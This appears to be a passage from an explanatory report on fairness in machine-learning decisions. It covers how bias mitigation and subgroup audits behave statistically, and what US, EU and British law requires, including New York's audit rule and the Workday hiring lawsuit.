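### When combined methods backfire

If different methods address different causes of bias, combining them should help more. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested this with twelve methods, alone and together, on seven kinds of model. They first used artificial medical datasets, most of which they gave one kind of bias. Single methods narrowed the gap between groups in true and false positive rates by 1.75 points on average and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Combinations narrowed the gap by 3.31 points on average and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

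The results were much worse on real patients. The task was to predict which people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, would have a stroke within two years. The subgroups combined race and sex.

| | Single methods | Combined methods |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that narrowed the gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Average change in the gap | +7.2 points | +16.3 points |
| Average change in accuracy | −1.5 points | −2.6 points |

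Some combinations did very well. Reweighting followed by an ensemble, which averages models trained on balanced samples, cut a random forest's gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 without lowering its accuracy. But choosing the best of many combinations after seeing the results also favours those that did well by chance.

One likely reason for the failures is that the test patients differed from the training patients. The test patients came from other states and later years, 28% of them were Black compared with 9% in training, and their stroke rate was 14.8% instead of 7.1%. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, split each dataset at random, so their training and test data were alike. A correction fitted to one population may not suit another, but Souligne and colleagues did not test this explanation.

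Some of the figures are also odd. The ordinary decision tree had a gap of 100 points, which is hard to believe when every subgroup had hundreds of test patients. For the support vector machine, the reported improvement from one combination is larger than the starting gap listed in the paper. The exact averages may therefore be unreliable, but it would still be unwise to assume that a method that works on standard datasets will work in a hospital.

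### Does mitigation take from some groups to give to others?

Critics of mitigation say that it helps one group only by hurting another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, a study of eight methods and 44 tasks that shares two authors with the eleven-method comparison. In tasks with one protected attribute, the privileged group's selection rate fell significantly in 52.0% of cases and rose in 7.4%. The unprivileged group's rate rose in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%.

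With two attributes, they ranked the four subgroups by how often their members had the favourable label in the training data. Seven methods and twelve tasks gave 84 cases:

| Subgroup | Selection rate rose | Selection rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| Most privileged | 15 | 41 |
| Second | 23 | 25 |
| Third | 38 | 12 |
| Least privileged | 57 | 4 |

Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off. It is at least better than "levelling down", in which mitigation makes the privileged group worse off and helps nobody. Earlier studies found levelling down in image and text models, which often fit their training data almost perfectly even under a fairness constraint, then do badly on new data. The models in this study were simpler and performed similarly on training data and new data, which may explain why the study found a trade-off instead of levelling down.

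"Zero-sum" overstates the trade-off. With MirrorFair, one of the best methods, the overall selection rate rose by 2.3 points. It would have stayed the same if every gain were matched by a loss.

One possible reply to the critics is to help the unprivileged group and leave everyone else alone. Chen and colleagues tried this by applying MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group and keeping the original predictions for the privileged group, which therefore lost nothing. The unprivileged group did as well as under ordinary MirrorFair, and accuracy was about the same. The overall selection rate rose by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 under ordinary MirrorFair. But the gap in selection rates between the groups was significantly wider than under ordinary MirrorFair in 16 of 32 tasks and narrower in only one.

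Raising the unprivileged group's selection rate to match the privileged group's was less practical because it made the model less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks.

This reply works only where the number of favourable decisions isn't limited. A court can rate more defendants as low risk, but an employer with ten vacancies can't hire an eleventh person. It also requires counting every extra approval as a benefit, even a loan to somebody who can't repay it.

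Worst-group training addresses the complaint about levelling down more directly. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) shows that no group has a higher error under this training than under a model that makes all the groups' errors equal. In the example with groups A and B, suppose another rule got 5% of A and 6% of B wrong. Requiring equal errors would rule it out in favour of the even rule, which is worse for A and no better for B. Worst-group training could produce this other rule, and the lexicographic version would produce it rather than the even one.

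This rule would still make 27 more mistakes about group A than the original lopsided rule, and 26 fewer about group B. Whether that is unfair to group A depends on whether its members had any claim to a rule that was so accurate for them because it was chosen with little regard for everyone else.

Multicalibration can sometimes avoid the conflict, because it adds information instead of shifting mistakes from some people to others. The bank that had refused all 100 applicants can now lend to the 50 with steady jobs, and the other 50 are no worse off. If the bank has only a fixed sum to lend, however, lending to those 50 still means lending less to other people.

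## How can small subgroups be checked reliably?

Making a model fair to many subgroups requires measuring how it treats each one, and most test sets are too small for that. Two sexes, six racial categories, three age bands, two disability statuses and eight religions combine into 576 subgroups. A test set of 10,000 people would contain only about 17 from each, even if every subgroup were equally common.

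For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ people, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the measured rate is 50% in a subgroup of 17 people, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 74%. The table shows how the margin grows as an auditor combines more attributes. Its last column gives the number of subgroups that a test at the 5% level would flag by chance if the model treated everyone alike.

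| Attributes combined | Subgroups | People in each | Margin (points) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Sex, race | 12 | 833 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Sex, race, age | 36 | 278 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Sex, race, age, disability | 72 | 139 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| All five | 576 | 17 | 24 | 29 |

Real subgroups vary in size, which makes the rare ones even harder to check. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It had 2,689 women and 620 women over 80, but only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 subgroups had fewer than 25 patients. Auditors often leave such subgroups out or merge them into "other", which can hide harm to them.

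True positive rates need even more data, because they are calculated only from people whose true label is favourable. If a quarter of a 17-person subgroup have that label, the rate depends on about four people.

### How small is too small?

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual fixed limit on gaps with a statistical test. The test calculates a range of plausible values for the gap between a subgroup's selection rate and everyone else's, and reports a violation only if the range excludes zero. For large subgroups it uses a standard formula, but that formula is unreliable for tiny ones. If a lender approves none of five applicants, the standard margin of error is zero, as if the true approval rate were certainly 0%. For small subgroups the test therefore uses a Bayesian method, which treats all possible rates as equally likely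 before updating on the data. For none out of five, this method gives a range of about 0% to 46% for the approval rate.

Ferrara and colleagues also work out how extreme a result must be to count as evidence of discrimination. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, it has to refuse at least 9 people in a subgroup of 10 before the test detects discrimination. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, the test cannot detect discrimination against a subgroup of fewer than 35 people, even if the lender refuses every one of them.

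By the same reasoning, a subgroup of 17 needs at least 13 refusals for the test to detect a gap when the overall refusal rate is 50%. If the lender's true refusal rate for this subgroup is 70%, the test would detect that 20-point gap only about 39% of the time.

On the COMPAS data, a fixed limit of 10 points flagged one small subgroup in roughly half of 20 random splits, whereas the test found no violation in any of them. The test was more consistent, but for a small subgroup, "no violation" may only mean that there is too little data to tell.

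*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns this kind of test into a score that counts only the part of a gap that exceeds the margin of error. With a margin of 24 points, a gap of 30 scores 6 and a gap of 20 scores zero. A model can therefore score zero because it is fair or because there is too little data to show that it isn't. The paper also proposes a training method that penalises a gap less when the evidence for it is weak, so that the model doesn't lose accuracy correcting noise. But real unfairness to a tiny subgroup will also get little correction.

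### Borrowing information from other subgroups

Hierarchical models get better estimates for small subgroups by assuming that subgroups resemble one another. They move each measured rate towards the average, and they move the rates of small subgroups furthest. One simple version, which Herlihy and colleagues tested, is

$$\hat\mu_a=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_a^2}\,(Z_a-\mu)$$

Here $Z_a$ is the measured rate for subgroup $a$ and $\mu$ is the average rate. $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance that chance adds to the measured rate, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true rates across subgroups.

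Suppose subgroups' true approval rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a lender approves 3 of 17 people in a subgroup, the measured rate is 18%, but the estimate of the true rate is 37%. If it approves 300 of 1,700, the measured rate is still 18%, and the estimate is also 18%, because chance could hardly explain such a low rate in so large a group.

Herlihy and colleagues' own method is a regression that also uses data from subgroups that share an attribute. Its estimate for Hispanic women over 80, for example, draws on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. To test the method, they repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions for which they knew the true rates. Their method and two simpler kinds of pooling were much more accurate than estimating each subgroup separately, especially for subgroups of 25 or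 fewer. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) also found that pooling improved both the estimates and their margins of error.

But the margins shrank by 20% at most. For a subgroup of 17, that would narrow a margin of 24 points to 19, about as much as testing ten more people would. The margins for the share of high-risk patients the model missed were still so wide that Herlihy and colleagues called the result inconclusive and warned against reading it as evidence of equal treatment.

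Pooling is also least reliable for a subgroup that the model treats unlike any other, as happens in fairness gerrymandering. If the lender's true approval rate for the 17-person subgroup is 18%, the pooled estimate of 37% hides more than half of the gap from the average. A simulation can easily miss this weakness. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) simulated school tests in which the true averages of subgroups with three students or fewer were near the overall average, so heavy pooling towards that average was bound to do well. Its average error for those subgroups was 6.8 points, compared with 19.3 for a method that borrowed mainly from similar subgroups. An auditor should therefore publish the unpooled figures alongside the pooled ones.

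Every method for checking subgroups depends on counting the sample correctly. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed 4,282 recordings used to test speech recognition software from five companies. When they treated every recording as independent, the effect of race on errors seemed to depend on gender. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers, and the sample size that matters here is the number of speakers. When the researchers averaged each speaker's results first, they no longer found clear evidence that the effect of race depended on gender.

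### Testing hundreds of subgroups

The simplest correction for multiple tests, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 576 tests, a result counts as evidence only if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 0.009% of the time. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, a subgroup of 17 would meet that threshold only if the lender refused all 17. The correction removes nearly all false alarms, but it also makes most real disparities undetectable.

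In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) argue that the correction should depend on whether the auditor wants to flag a subgroup or certify that the model treats it well. A wrong flag does less harm than a wrong certification, so they apply a looser standard to flags. They limit the expected share of flags that are false, using a standard method called Benjamini–Hochberg. The auditor calculates a p-value for each subgroup, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real problem, and sorts them from smallest to largest. With 576 subgroups and a 10% limit on false flags, the cut-off for the $k$th p-value is $k \times 0.1/576$. The auditor finds the last p-value below its cut-off and flags that subgroup and every one before it. The cut-off rises from 0.017% for the first p-value to 0.35% for the twentieth, so this method usually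 finds more real problems than Bonferroni.

Cherian and Candès require a high probability that all the certificates are correct at once. They redraw the test set at random many times, measure how large the errors get across all the subgroups, and set the margins accordingly. This accounts for overlap between subgroups. For example, Black women are also counted in the results for women.

An audit of COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants used the looser standard to look for groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average. It flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25. Among Black defendants, it found the high rates mainly in younger people.

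Certifying that a model is fair takes much more data. In one experiment on artificial data, the method certified only 15% of the subgroups that truly met the standard when it had 100 test examples, and 74% when it had 1,600.

When there are too many subgroups to list, an auditor can search for the worst-treated one, as Němeček and colleagues do. But the worst result out of many is often partly due to chance. Cherian and Candès suggest searching one part of the test data and then checking the result on the rest, although this leaves fewer people for each step.

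### Collecting more data or checking fewer subgroups

The most dependable way to check a small subgroup is to collect more data about it. Measuring a rate of about 50% to within 10 points takes about 96 people. A hospital with 6 Hispanic women over 80 among its 5,000 test patients would need around 80,000 patients to include 96 of them by random sampling, but only 90 more if it looked for them specifically. This assumes that the extra patients are typical of the subgroup, which they may not be if they all come from one clinic. The hospital also has to give these patients less weight when it calculates results for women as a whole.

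An auditor can also limit the list to subgroups that earlier evidence suggests are at risk. With ten subgroups instead of 576, the Bonferroni level is 0.5%, and 15 refusals out of 17 would be enough, rather than all 17. But this works only if the earlier evidence covers the subgroups that are at risk. A list based on Crenshaw's court cases would have missed the low résumé scores that some language models gave Black men.

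The auditor must also fix the list before seeing any results, because picking ten subgroups after looking at all 576 brings back the problem of multiple tests. Ferrara and colleagues warn that an auditor could hide bias by choosing the most favourable measure, and they urge auditors to report every measure they tested.

### When nobody recorded the attribute

Many organisations can't run these checks because they don't know people's protected attributes. Kokhlikyan and colleagues say that access to this information is often limited by privacy rules or gaps in the data. A lender may never have asked about religion or disability, sometimes because it believes the law forbids asking. Even if it asks, some people will decline to answer, and the model may treat them differently from those who answer.

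Some auditors guess the missing attribute from names or addresses, but wrong guesses can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose an auditor in the earlier town with two postcodes assumes that everyone in the North belongs to group A and everyone in the South to group B. The loan officers' true gap of 40 points then looks like 24, because each inferred group contains people from both real groups. The model approved everyone in the North and nobody in the South, so its true gap of 60 points looks like 100. The auditor would conclude that the model had more than quadrupled the officers' gap, when it had increased it by half.

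Guesses about who belongs to a group are even less reliable when the group is small. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people belong to a minority, and software correctly classifies 95% of members and 95% of everyone else. It finds 190 of the 200 members but wrongly adds 490 other people, so only 28% of the people it labels as members actually belong to the minority. If a model approves 20% of the minority and 50% of everyone else, the 30-point gap will look like about 8 points when measured with these labels. Herlihy and colleagues add that assigning people to contested categories such as race or gender can put members of marginalised groups at risk, particularly when the categories are guessed.

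It is safer for an outside auditor to hold the sensitive information. People tell the auditor their race or religion, the company sends the auditor its predictions, and the company gets back only the rates for each subgroup. The tests by Cherian and Candès need predictions and outcomes but not the model, so the company can keep its model secret. With some kinds of encryption, the company and the auditor can calculate joint totals without seeing each other's records.

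Protecting privacy reduces an audit's accuracy most where data are already scarce. Publishing that none of three applicants got a loan would reveal what happened to each of them, so auditors may withhold small counts or add random errors to them. An error of three approvals changes the approval rate by 18 percentage points in a subgroup of 17, but by only 0.2 points in a subgroup of 1,700.

### A moral and statistical dilemma

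Himmelreich and colleagues argue that small subgroups raise a moral problem as well as a statistical one. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A fair model must be fair to people who share a combination of attributes.
2. Nobody can be confident that a model is fair without checking.
3. Groups defined by combinations of attributes tend to be small.
4. Checks on small groups give uncertain results.

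An auditor therefore seems forced to choose between leaving out small groups, whose members may be at particular risk, and including them, which means passing or failing a model partly by chance.

Each response above is an attempt to avoid the dilemma by weakening one of these steps. Checking only a short list of subgroups means either giving up on fairness to the others or assuming they are safe. Targeted sampling provides more data even for a small group. Pooling reduces uncertainty in the results, provided the subgroups really are alike. Targeted sampling requires the least guesswork, but nobody can do it for all 576 subgroups at once.

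Himmelreich and colleagues propose checking small subgroups with simple hypothesis tests. This suits their suggestion that every group should get enough of some good, because a test can compare a group with a fixed minimum. Suppose a model must be right about at least 80% of each subgroup, and an auditor tests it on 17 people at the 5% level. Being right about 10 or fewer is good evidence that the model falls short, and being right about all 17 is good evidence that it meets the minimum. Any result from 11 to 16 is inconclusive.

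Deciding what to do with those open cases is the difficult part. If a model passes unless someone proves harm, most tiny subgroups will pass by default, and the developer has a reason not to collect more data. If it fails unless the developer proves it is good enough, the incentive is better, but many good models will fail. For example, a model that is right for 90% of a subgroup would get all 17 people right only about one time in six. The most honest solution is to report the open cases as unknown, not as a pass or a fail.

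### A checking procedure

These steps combine the methods above with the earlier evidence that mitigation for one attribute can harm another:

1. **Plan the check.** Before looking at any results, write down the attributes, the fairness measures, the largest acceptable gap and the subgroups that earlier evidence suggests are at risk.
2. **Test every attribute before mitigation.** Use people who were not in the training data, and record each attribute's gap and margin of error.
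3. **Test every attribute again after mitigation.** Include the attributes that the mitigation did not target, and use the same people as before. If mitigation changes 5% of the decisions in a subgroup of 139, the margin on the change in its approval rate is about 4 points. With a different set of people each time, it would be about 12.
4. **Test the combinations that the data can support.** Start with pairs of attributes, then add more as long as the margin of error is smaller than the acceptable gap. If that gap is 10 points, the table at the start of this section would allow combinations of sex, race, age and disability, but not all five attributes together. Since real subgroups differ in size, make this decision for each one separately.
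5. **Correct for the number of tests.** Use the looser standard to flag possible harm and the stricter one to certify that a gap is acceptable.
6. **Report the rest as unknown.** Give the size and margin of error for each of these subgroups. With an acceptable gap of 10 points, a measured gap of 6 with a margin of 8 belongs here, because the true gap could be zero or as large as 14. Collect more data first for the unknown subgroups that seem most at risk, then test them again on the new data.

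## What does the law require to be checked?

The law requires very little checking compared with what it forbids. An employer in the United States, the European Union or Britain can break discrimination law by using a biased model, even if it never tested the model, but few rules require testing. Those that do usually cover fewer attributes than discrimination law protects.

### Protected classes and their combinations

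These are the main lists for employment:

| | Protected characteristics | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Race, colour, religion, sex (including pregnancy, sexual orientation and gender identity), national origin, age from 40, disability, genetic information | Not mentioned in the statutes, but some courts accept them |
| European Union | Sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Restricted by a 2016 court ruling, but recognised in pay law |
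| Great Britain | Age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, sexual orientation | Section 14 of the Equality Act 2010 covers pairs, but the government shelved it |

The lists change with the decision. American credit law, for instance, adds marital status and income from public assistance but leaves out disability.

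Not every US court followed the reasoning in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*. In *Jefferies v. Harris County* (1980), a federal appeals court held that discrimination against Black women can exist even when an employer treats Black men and white women fairly. Since January 2025, California's civil rights statutes have explicitly covered combinations of protected characteristics.

The EU's highest court reasoned more like the judge in *DeGraffenreid*. David Parris, an Irish lecturer, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension, but the scheme required couples to have married or registered a partnership before the employee turned 60. Ireland didn't recognise same-sex partnerships until Parris was over 60, so a gay man of his age could never qualify. In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the court found no discrimination by age and none by sexual orientation. It then held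 that a rule can't discriminate on a combination of grounds if it doesn't discriminate on either ground alone. Read literally, that would excuse a model that is biased against a combination of groups, as long as it shows no bias on any single ground. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency recognises sex discrimination combined with other grounds, but it doesn't require employers to collect data on those other grounds.

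Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 would have let people sue over direct discrimination based on a combination of two protected characteristics. The government announced in 2011 that it would not bring the section into force, and in 2025 a later government consulted on reviving it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law divides discrimination into two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others without a good enough reason. European and British law make a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

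The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required diplomas and test scores that excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven connection to the jobs. In 1991, Congress added the theory to Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. Once a worker proves that a practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

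Disparate impact claims matter for machine learning because a model trained without a race column gives little evidence of intent. The plaintiff has to prove a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that the practice caused the disparity.

The usual first test for a disparity is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines issued in 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate and treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a screening tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants:

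$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{170/390}{412/797}=\frac{43.6\%}{51.7\%}=0.84$$

The tool passes, but the rule is only a rough guide. A court can still find a disparity when the ratio is above 0.80 if the sample is large enough to rule out chance.

### What the federal government stopped doing

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies, as far as the law allows, to stop enforcing disparate impact liability, arguing that it pushes businesses into racial balancing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, has deleted its guidance on how to assess adverse impact from AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The EEOC also told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate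 impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The order could not repeal Title VII or overrule the Supreme Court. Workers can still sue, and states can still enforce their own laws. But workers have lost an agency with the power to demand an employer's data, a serious loss when the disparity is inside a model that no applicant can inspect.

### New York City's audit

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age, disability or religion.

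The requirement to check combinations of sex and race is unusual, and the rule's example shows why it is useful. In it, a résumé-screening tool assesses 2,571 people whose sex and race are known. The ratio for women is 0.979, and no racial group's ratio is below 0.84. But among the 14 combinations, Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, which fails the four-fifths test.

Only 17 of the applicants are Native American women, and the tool selected 7 of them. If it had selected one more, their impact ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets the auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which here means fewer than 52 people. The auditor could therefore omit the only ratio below 0.80. The summary would still have to give that group's size and selection rate and explain the omission.

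A percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small to audit, and a minimum number of people would work better. PwC (2026) published an audit based on 95,715 application records, and 2% of that is about 1,900 people. An auditor could measure a selection rate for 1,900 people to within about 2 percentage points, so there would be no statistical reason to leave them out.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In the rule's second example, 3 of 12 Asian women and 12 of 16 Hispanic men score above it, which gives a ratio of 0.33. The rule sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, though the published figures might help someone sue.

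The rule also applies only when an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs a score equally with an interview can argue that it needs no audit.

When there is too little real data, auditors can use test data. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026), which covered Eightfold's AI interviewer, used synthetic candidates to test for bias by race and by combinations of race and sex. Language models played the candidates, and only the candidates' names indicated their race and sex. Such a test can catch a tool that reacts to names, but it could miss one that gives people lower scores for their accent or the way they describe their careers.

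The law has been in force since July 2023. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that in December 2025 New York State's comptroller found significant gaps in the city's enforcement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists no changes to the audit rules, so the audit is unlikely to cover age or disability soon.

### Colorado, Illinois and California

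Colorado's 2024 AI law would have imposed a much broader duty, requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination across a long list of characteristics, including age and disability. The law never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and on May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and focuses on notices, documentation and consumers' rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them (DLA Piper, 2026, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*).

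The new law is due to start on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. Business groups wanted more time, and Jordan Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. But the draft rules of October 6 kept the January date. It still stood on November 20, when Zweifel-Keegan (2026) wrote in *A view from DC* that California's privacy rules on automated decisions would also start on January 1.

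In Illinois, by contrast, the Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment since January 1, 2026, as Cunningham and Witt describe. It also requires employers to give notice when they use AI for employment purposes. The ban covers every class the Act protects and specifically forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected class. The Act leaves employers to decide what to test.

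Under California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, a court or agency can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how well it did so and how it responded to the results, though the rules don't require an audit. This seems a better incentive than New York's fixed list, because an employer that tested only for racial bias would have little evidence to offer in a case about age. But an employer can't be sure in advance how much testing is enough.

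### The EU AI Act and British law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to its risk. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and access to education. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. This requirement covers all six of the EU's protected grounds, while New York's audit covers only two. However, the article doesn't specify a fairness measure or an acceptable gap between groups, and it doesn't explicitly mention combinations of protected grounds.

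Article 10 is also mainly about data, but a model can add a disparity that its data do not contain. Other parts of the Act partly fill this gap. The technical documentation must describe how the provider measures potentially discriminatory impacts. Article 15 requires systems that keep learning after release to be designed to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, as happened in the predictive policing simulation.

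Testing for bias often requires information that privacy law restricts. EU law gives special protection to data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not to data on sex or age. Article 10(5) of the 2024 text therefore allowed providers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They also have to restrict access to the data, avoid passing them on and delete them once the bias is corrected.

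In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would extend this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI but don't build it. The package would also delay the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and lending from August 2, 2026, the start date in the 2024 text, to as late as December 2027. Providers should therefore check the dates in the Act's current consolidated version. Wider permission would help with checks on race and disability, but it would not require anyone to disclose that information.

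Britain's Equality Act requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, but it does not require private companies to test their algorithms. The Court of Appeal applied the public bodies' duty to AI in *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used face recognition in public without finding out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. The court ruled that the police had breached their duty, even though nobody had proved that the software was biased. Failing to check is therefore unlawful in itself, at least for public bodies. The duty covers eight of the nine protected characteristics in full.

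### What *Mobley v. Workday* shows about narrow audits

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's hiring platform and says he was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that they all share the question of whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on older applicants, even if employers weighed its recommendations differently.

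*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a June 22, 2026 ruling that has since widened the case. The judge let claims under California law proceed and let one plaintiff argue that hiring tools can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. The judge dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

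Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports that an outside firm audited Spotlight, one of the tools in dispute, and found "no evidence of disparate impact" in March 2026. The firm studied six months of applications to Workday itself for jobs around New York City, and only for the five job profiles with the most applicants. Workday's description of the audit mentions data on gender and race but not on age or disability.

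Even if that result is right, it can't address most of the lawsuit. A tool can pass an audit for race and sex and still reject most older applicants, as in the earlier hiring example. The audit also covers only one employer, while the plaintiffs want to represent people who applied to hundreds, and Workday says that results may differ elsewhere. The audit is still relevant evidence about race and gender at Workday, and no court has found that any of the company's tools discriminate.

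Workday's defence now relies partly on missing data. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of November 10, 2026. In one, Workday opposed a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. In the other, it asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of them. It also said the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data that Workday and others handed over contained no ages.

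Workday also challenged causation. It said applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed tool as from nearly 500 that had not. The comparison would be useful if it used rejection rates by age, but applicants' accounts can't show whether the tool made a difference. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### Can mitigation itself be discrimination?

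Suppose a lender or employer finds a gap between men and women and fixes it by using a protected attribute, setting the cut-off score at 60 for men and 50 for women. If a man and a woman both score 55, only the woman passes, because of her sex. This looks like disparate treatment of the man.

This kind of fix is probably illegal for American employers. Since 1991, Title VII has banned adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Many post-processing methods do this, including Reject Option Classification and Fairlearn's Threshold Optimizer.

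Changing the training is harder to classify. Reweighting uses the protected attribute while the model is being built, but the finished model can work without it, so two applicants who differ only in race get the same decision. Opponents argue that choosing weights by race is still acting because of race. They can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because few Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence that it would lose a disparate impact case. Mitigation can also leave some people worse off, since Chen, Li and colleagues found that it often lowers the privileged group's selection rate.

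Defenders reply that nobody is entitled to the first model a developer trains. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in 2022 that removing unfairness from a model while building it need not count as discrimination against anyone. *Ricci* gives this argument some support, because the court objected to discarding results after people had taken the exam and relied on it, but accepted that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that is fair to every race. An employer that must adopt a less discriminatory alternative can also hardly find one without comparing groups.

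The defenders have the better argument for changes such as collecting more data, correcting faulty labels or choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models, provided the employer makes them before anyone's application depends on the result. Their argument is weaker for weights chosen to hit a target selection rate for each race, since these come close to the racial balancing that courts dislike. The courts have not settled exactly which changes are lawful. Measuring a gap is much safer than making any of these changes, because it doesn't affect anyone's outcome.

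European and British law allow some positive action but not automatic preferences. Under section 159 of the Equality Act, a British employer can favour a candidate from a disadvantaged group over another candidate only if the two are equally qualified, and cannot have a policy of always doing so. A separate cut-off for each group would rarely meet these conditions.

The risk also depends on the attribute. American federal law doesn't let people without a disability sue because an employer favoured disabled applicants. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the federal age discrimination law allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones. The ban on adjusted scores doesn't mention age or disability. Federal law therefore gives employers the most freedom to correct bias on age and disability, which Workday's published audit doesn't mention and New York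 City doesn't require anyone to check.
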